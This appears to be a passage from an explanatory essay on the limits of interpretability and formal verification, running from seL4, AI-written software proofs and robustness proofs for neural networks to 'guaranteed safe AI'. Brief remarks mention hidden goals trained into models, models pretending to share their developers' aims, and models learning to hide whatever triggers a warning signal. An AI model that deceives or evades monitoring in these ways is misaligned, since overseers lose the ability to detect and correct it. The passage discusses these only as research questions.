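They then looked for these elements in 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning tended to become incoherent when they went wrong, but the models' reasoning stayed highly coherent, so a reader can't rely on confusion in the text as a warning that a model has gone wrong. Models also tended to start building a solution before they had set out the problem.

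This method classifies the procedure written in the text. A model may write "let me check that" even if nothing in the network compares two results. An experiment at the end of the study gives better evidence about the computation. When Li and colleagues instructed models to follow the order of steps found in successful reasoning, the strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, though weaker models got worse. Changing the written procedure changed the answers, so the text was part of how the models solved those problems.

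### Full understanding or useful parts

Since 2025, interpretability researchers have disagreed openly about how much of a network's algorithm they should try to recover. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks a practical problem, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest method first. One such task is uncovering a hidden goal that was deliberately trained into a model.

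Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's testing of Sonnet 4.5. A steering vector from a single pair of prompts changed what Anthropic concluded from its tests, though its researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. Sparse dictionaries, on which the field had spent years, did no better. Google DeepMind's researchers had also expected probes built on dictionary features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they report that this was mostly false. They cite the errors that dictionaries still leave and the way networks compensate for disabled parts. They still consider dictionaries useful for finding things nobody thought to look for.

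*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the field's original goal of fully understanding models. It compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Full understanding matters most when two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour, such as that a model shares its developers' aims or that it is pretending to. The essay also argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works.

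The essay's evidence is that circuits are getting simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how a model completes a sentence with the right name. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the neurons entirely. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of about the same complexity with around six channels and neurons. However, OpenAI found them in models it had trained from scratch to have few connections. The essay's author guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

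One reader replied that being certain of any answer about a network requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in it makes the answer wrong, which seems out of reach for a large model. Another defended the ambitious goal by arguing that training a model against a warning signal rewards it for hiding whatever sets off the signal, and that a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The reply was that most progress comes in small steps.

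The two sides also measure progress differently. DeepMind's team wants ambitious work to be judged by its results on practical tasks, like any other method. The OpenAI essay proposes measuring how well an explanation can replace the part of the network it describes, and acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest such measures. Its author concludes that the field has plenty of room to improve, while DeepMind's team has moved most of its effort elsewhere after looking at much the same record.

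## How far down can a formal specification guarantee a running system?

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a system, including those no tester thought of. To prove that a system is correct, someone must first write a formal specification, which states in mathematical language what the system must do. The proof then has to connect the specification to a running machine made of code, a compiler's output and silicon. Computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much of this connection a proof can establish.

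### From specification to chip

The proofs that make this connection are called refinement proofs. A detailed description refines a more abstract one if the abstract one allows everything that the detailed one can do. If *B* stands for the set of possible behaviours and ⊆ means "is contained in", the whole chain is:

$$B(\text{chip}) \subseteq B(\text{machine code}) \subseteq B(\text{program}) \subseteq B(\text{specification})$$

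If every link holds and the specification allows no crashes, the chip never crashes.

Suppose a specification requires a program to return the position of the largest number in a list. For the list 4, 9, 9, it allows either position 2 or position 3.

The program scans the list from left to right and stores the position of the largest number so far, updating it only when it finds a larger one. To prove the program correct, we show that the stored position always holds the largest number seen so far. This is true after the first number, and each step keeps it true, so it is true at the end. For 4, 9, 9 the program returns 2, which the specification allows.

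The next link connects the program to machine code. Suppose the processor stores whole numbers from −128 to 127, and the machine code compares two numbers by subtracting one from the other and checking whether the result is negative. To compare 100 with −100, it computes 200, which doesn't fit and wraps around to −56. It therefore treats 100 as the smaller number, and the link fails. The link holds if all the numbers are between 0 and 127, because their differences always fit. A proof of this link therefore needs a condition like that one, and someone has to show that the rest of the software never breaks it.

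Refinement doesn't preserve every property. A specification might allow a program to print any digit. A program that prints the last digit of the user's PIN meets that specification but reveals a secret, so secrecy has to be proved separately.

Each link also relies on a model of the level below. The proof about the program uses a mathematical model of what the programming language's instructions do, and the proof about the machine code uses a model of the processor. A chip designer can prove that a circuit matches the processor model, but only by treating transistors as perfect switches. Engineers have to measure real transistors to find out whether they behave that way.

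### Two objections from the 1980s

In *Program verification*, the philosopher James Fetzer (1988) argued that this last step defeats program verification, which rests on an ambiguity between algorithms and running programs. In his view, we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a physical cause of events, and logic alone cannot guarantee what a physical cause will do. Fetzer concluded that verification could not completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

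Computer scientists reacted angrily. A published letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field and said that the field's goal had never been an absolute guarantee. Much later, Ladkin (2019) offered a short refutation in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. The message argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. Verification is therefore possible, because any program meets a specification that is true of everything, and the proof takes one step.

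Ladkin's argument refutes the claim that nobody can verify a program, but the proof in this example shows nothing about what the program will do. Fetzer is still right on the narrower point that no proof can rule out a faulty chip, and people who verify software for a living accept this. That is a reason to state what a proof assumes about the hardware, but the proof is worth having because a program with a logical error will fail even on perfect hardware.

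Fetzer's objection concerns the bottom of the chain. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), presented at a conference on preventing accidental nuclear war, raises an objection about the top. In October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The officers assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

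The program worked as designed, but its designers' model of the sky assumed that large radar echoes came from missiles. They would have based a specification on the same model, so a proof that the program met that specification would not have revealed the problem. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to replace the term "correctness" with "relative consistency", because such a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree.

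Even in pure arithmetic, a specification can miss what its author meant. Smith imagines asking for a program that takes a number *C* and finds *A* and *B* with *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which is correct but useless. If the specification adds that neither answer may be 1, the program returns −1 and −14. Requiring both answers to be greater than 1 would solve this, but then no program could meet the specification for 7, which has no such factors.

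Physical objects are even harder to specify. A specification for a refrigerator might require it to keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees, but would probably not forbid it from flinging things out when someone opens the door. A perfectly good refrigerator would also fail this specification if its owner put a working toaster inside. People reading a contract fill in such unstated conditions with common sense, but a proof can't rely on common sense.

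Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, says in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, software that met its specification perfectly would not have prevented most of them.

### What seL4 proved

Smith also complained that verification could handle only a few hundred lines of code, but it can now handle far more. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers finished proving that its C code does what its specification requires and nothing else. Software called a proof assistant checked every step of the proof.

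They later extended the chain in both directions. For some versions of seL4, automatic tools verify that the machine code matches the C code, so users don't have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the specification itself enforces security by preventing one application from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or reading its information without permission.

According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

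The developers list what they take for granted in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. These are the main items:

- About 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version, written by hand for entering and leaving the kernel and for controlling the hardware, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel leave it in the right initial state.
- The processor works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
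- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, the model includes every channel through which information could escape.

The developers know that the last assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing, and a program may be able to infer a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof still holds for the channels in the model, such as stored data.

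This list answers much of Fetzer's objection, because someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. The developers say that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory can break any guarantee, and testing the software doesn't help against that either.

seL4's developers report that more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009 have revealed no departures from the specification in the kernel's verified code. They did find small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proofs left out, including the start-up code and assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. This is the developers' own record, but outsiders had a similar experience with CompCert, a C compiler with a comparable proof. They used about six years of processor time to generate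 random programs that might expose errors, and by 2011 CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which they could not find any wrongly translated code.

The kernel can follow its specification exactly and still surprise people, because the proof doesn't rule out behavior that the specification allows but users dislike. The developers therefore still test verified code to find out whether the specification describes what they intended.

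### Proofs that AI writes

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced proofs for 123 widely used software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the proofs and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the proofs' total length as 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library.

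The specifications came from existing tests. Programmers had already written small programs that feed random data to each library in the hope of making it crash, a practice called fuzzing. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expectation behind each test into a statement about every possible input:

| | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Fuzz test | The program didn't crash on the inputs that someone tried |
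| Proof | The program exits normally on every input under 64 MB |

The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover a noticeable fraction of them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points into the libraries. They hold for programs that each run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Claude also patched bugs during the work, so some proofs apply to repaired code. The work took a few weeks.

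Comparing those weeks with seL4's 20 person-years is a little unfair, because the seL4 proof covers much more. It shows that the kernel does the right thing in every situation, while these proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. For example, a library that turned every photograph upside down could still pass. Ruling out crashes and memory errors is still valuable, because attackers commonly use them to break into systems.

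A few weeks later, Google DeepMind worked on a more demanding property. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified the library that implements the messaging app Signal's encryption. Its agents proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code and are about 6.5 million lines long. They rest on about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust, which contain the specifications and the processor model.

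People don't need to read the 6.5 million lines. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models are well suited to writing proofs because the proof checker rejects anything they make up, and they have to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately.

But a proof checker cannot detect that a specification states the wrong requirement. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, make this point about the work of an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise a software kit and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider the bugs real and the method excellent for finding more, but deny that it shows the code is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become easier to produce, choosing the model and specification takes up more of the work. An AI model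 that wrote both the factoring program and Smith's first specification could produce a valid proof even if the program factored 14 as 1 × 14.

In Chaudhuri's project, a person guides the agent that writes the specifications, and the agents that write proofs can't change the approved version. The 26,000 lines are still a lot to read, but they are about 0.4% of the length of the proof.

### What a robustness proof states

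The chain from specification to machine code begins with a statement of what the program should do, and nobody can write that statement for most neural networks. For example, no formula defines which images show a cat. Researchers therefore usually prove a more modest property called robustness, which means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer.

Let *x*\* be an image and let *f*(*x*) be the network's score for the label it gave to *x*\*, minus its highest score for any other label, when it looks at image *x*. The property is:

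$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The number ε limits how much the image may change. A common way to prove the property is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take a tiny network with two inputs and

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Suppose the inputs are 0.5 and 0.6 and each may change by up to 0.1. Then *x*₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and *x*₂ is between 0.5 and 0.7. The lowest possible value of *f* is 2 × 0.4 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the label never changes. This one calculation covers all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. If each input may change by up to 0.2, the lowest value is 2 × 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the property is false.

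This method is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one. For example, if a network subtracts a number between 0.4 and 0.6 from itself, the result is always 0, but the method treats the two numbers as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Methods that always find the right answer exist for some kinds of network, but the problem is NP-complete, so they can take far too long on large networks.

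Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. If a network classifies a stop sign as a tree, the proof may show that it classifies every similar picture as a tree.

### The network that actually runs

A more surprising gap is between the proof and the hardware. The proof treats the weights and activations as real numbers, with unlimited digits. A chip stores only a fixed number of digits and rounds the rest, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes 1,000 + 1 as 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

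*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same example for actual computer formats. In double precision, evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 is rounded down to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result also depends on the format, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

Chips that run neural networks split long sums among many processors, and the order of addition may vary from one run to the next. A deployed network can therefore have several possible outputs for one input. If *r*(*x*) is the set of all of them, the property worth proving is:

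$$z \ge 0 \quad \text{for every allowed } x \text{ and every } z \in r(x)$$

Szász and colleagues prove that a verification method can be sound for a network computed in real numbers and still be wrong about the deployed network. Using more precise arithmetic in the proof doesn't help, because it only makes the result more accurate for the real-number network. They also built networks whose behavior depended on the machine running them, and every verifier they tested got these networks wrong.

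An attacker would have to design such a network, and rounding in an ordinary one usually changes the scores very little. If the proof shows that the right label leads by at least 0.1, and no hardware can shift the scores by more than 0.001, the result still holds when the network runs. But someone has to establish the limit on that shift for the deployed network, which standard robustness proofs don't do. One alternative is fixed-point arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of decimal places and the total rounding error has a known limit.

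Rounding visibly affects language models too. At a setting called temperature zero, a program that generates text always takes the most probable token instead of picking one at random, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by asking one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers.

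The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other 8 gave it as New York City. The two continuations presumably had nearly equal scores, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to reverse their order, and every later token depended on that choice. According to He's group, the differences came mainly from the way servers process several users' requests together, because the number of requests changed the order of the additions. After the group rewrote the software to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were the same, though the model ran more slowly. Fixing the order removes the variation on one setup, but it doesn't make the result equal to that of exact arithmetic with real numbers.

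### Shortening a proof by knowing the algorithm

Proofs about whole networks, as opposed to the surroundings of one input, tend to be impossibly long. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten them by using what researchers had learned about a network's algorithm. They trained small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A theorem about such a network has the form

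$$\text{average accuracy over all lists} \ge b$$

and a proof is better if *b* is closer to the true accuracy.

There are only 64⁴ possible lists, or about 17 million, so one can try them all. This gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding and quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

Gross and colleagues looked inside the networks and found a simple algorithm. The network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the list has little effect. In the list 20, 60, 59, 5, the number 60 gets about 77% of the attention and 59 gets nearly all the rest, so the output is 60.

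A proof can use these facts to skip most of the cases. Roughly, if the network handles all the simpler lists with at most three different numbers, one can infer how it handles the others. Further shortcuts use more of the algorithm:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷, or about 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler lists | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.31% |
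| Use more of the algorithm | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The figures are averages over 151 networks. Checking the simpler lists makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making it another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Some of the proofs guarantee practically nothing.

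The guarantee gets weaker because the algorithm doesn't explain everything in the network. An ablation would set the unexplained parts to zero or an average, but a proof has to assume that they do as much damage as possible. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 and ten unexplained parts can each change that lead by up to 0.2 in either direction. On real inputs the changes mostly cancel, but the proof must allow for a total of 2, which is enough to overturn the answer. These errors accumulate as networks get larger, and Gross and colleagues consider this the main obstacle to wider use of the method.

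*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method as a way to judge explanations of networks, since a wrong explanation gives a poor guarantee and a needlessly complicated one gives a long proof. This could help with the problem of algorithms that match a network only because the translation between them performs the computation. The proof would have to include that translation, which would probably make it as long as checking every input.

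So far, though, the evidence comes from very small networks whose task can be defined exactly in one sentence. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good chatbot answer, and the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave rely on judgment in the cases where a proof would be most useful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to apply this kind of proof to the effects of AI systems on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may guarantee only that the probability of harm stays below a limit.

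For an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how a dose changes the patient's blood sugar, and the specification would set the range in which blood sugar must stay. The verifier would show that the pump's controller keeps it there with a probability of, say, at least 99.9999%.

Smith's objection applies to both inputs to this proof. The patient may fall ill, skip a meal or pull out the tube, and the model may include none of these. A safe blood sugar level is also only part of what the patient would count as being unharmed. It is hard to see how one would even begin to list the relevant effects of an AI system that advises millions of people or runs a company.

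A simple inequality shows how much this matters:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm} \mid \text{model is right}) + P(\text{model is wrong})$$

If the proof limits the first term to one in a million but there is a 5% chance that the model leaves out something important, the overall limit is 5.0001%. A better proof would hardly change that figure, and lowering it substantially would require better evidence about patients, which has to come from observation.

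Defenders of the proposal reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a wide range of possibilities, as a proof about ranges of inputs does. The pump's designers could prove that the controller works whichever meals the patient skips. They could also add a monitor that switches to a simple, cautious program when blood sugar changes in a way the model rules out. Defenders also argue that the approach can begin with narrow tasks. Smith thought that models had the best chance in orderly domains such as warehouse inventories and flight paths.

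These replies seem right for the pump, but each has a drawback. The more possibilities a model allows, the fewer useful actions anyone can prove safe, and a controller that must be safe in every conceivable case may never give any insulin. A monitor helps only if it detects the problem in time to act. In 1960, the radar's readings looked like a real attack, and the mistake was revealed by news about Khrushchev's travels, which no radar model would have contained.

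The proofs of late 2026 bear mostly on the verifier. They suggest that AI systems will soon be able to supply very long proofs cheaply, which was in serious doubt when people assessed the proposal in 2024. These proofs were about programs on processors, where the "world" is a machine that people designed and documented, and where a crash is easy to define. An engineer could use the same methods on the software around an AI system, for example to prove that an agent cannot send an email without a person's approval, because the code determines what counts as sending and approving. Proving that the approved emails will do no harm would require a model of the people who read them.
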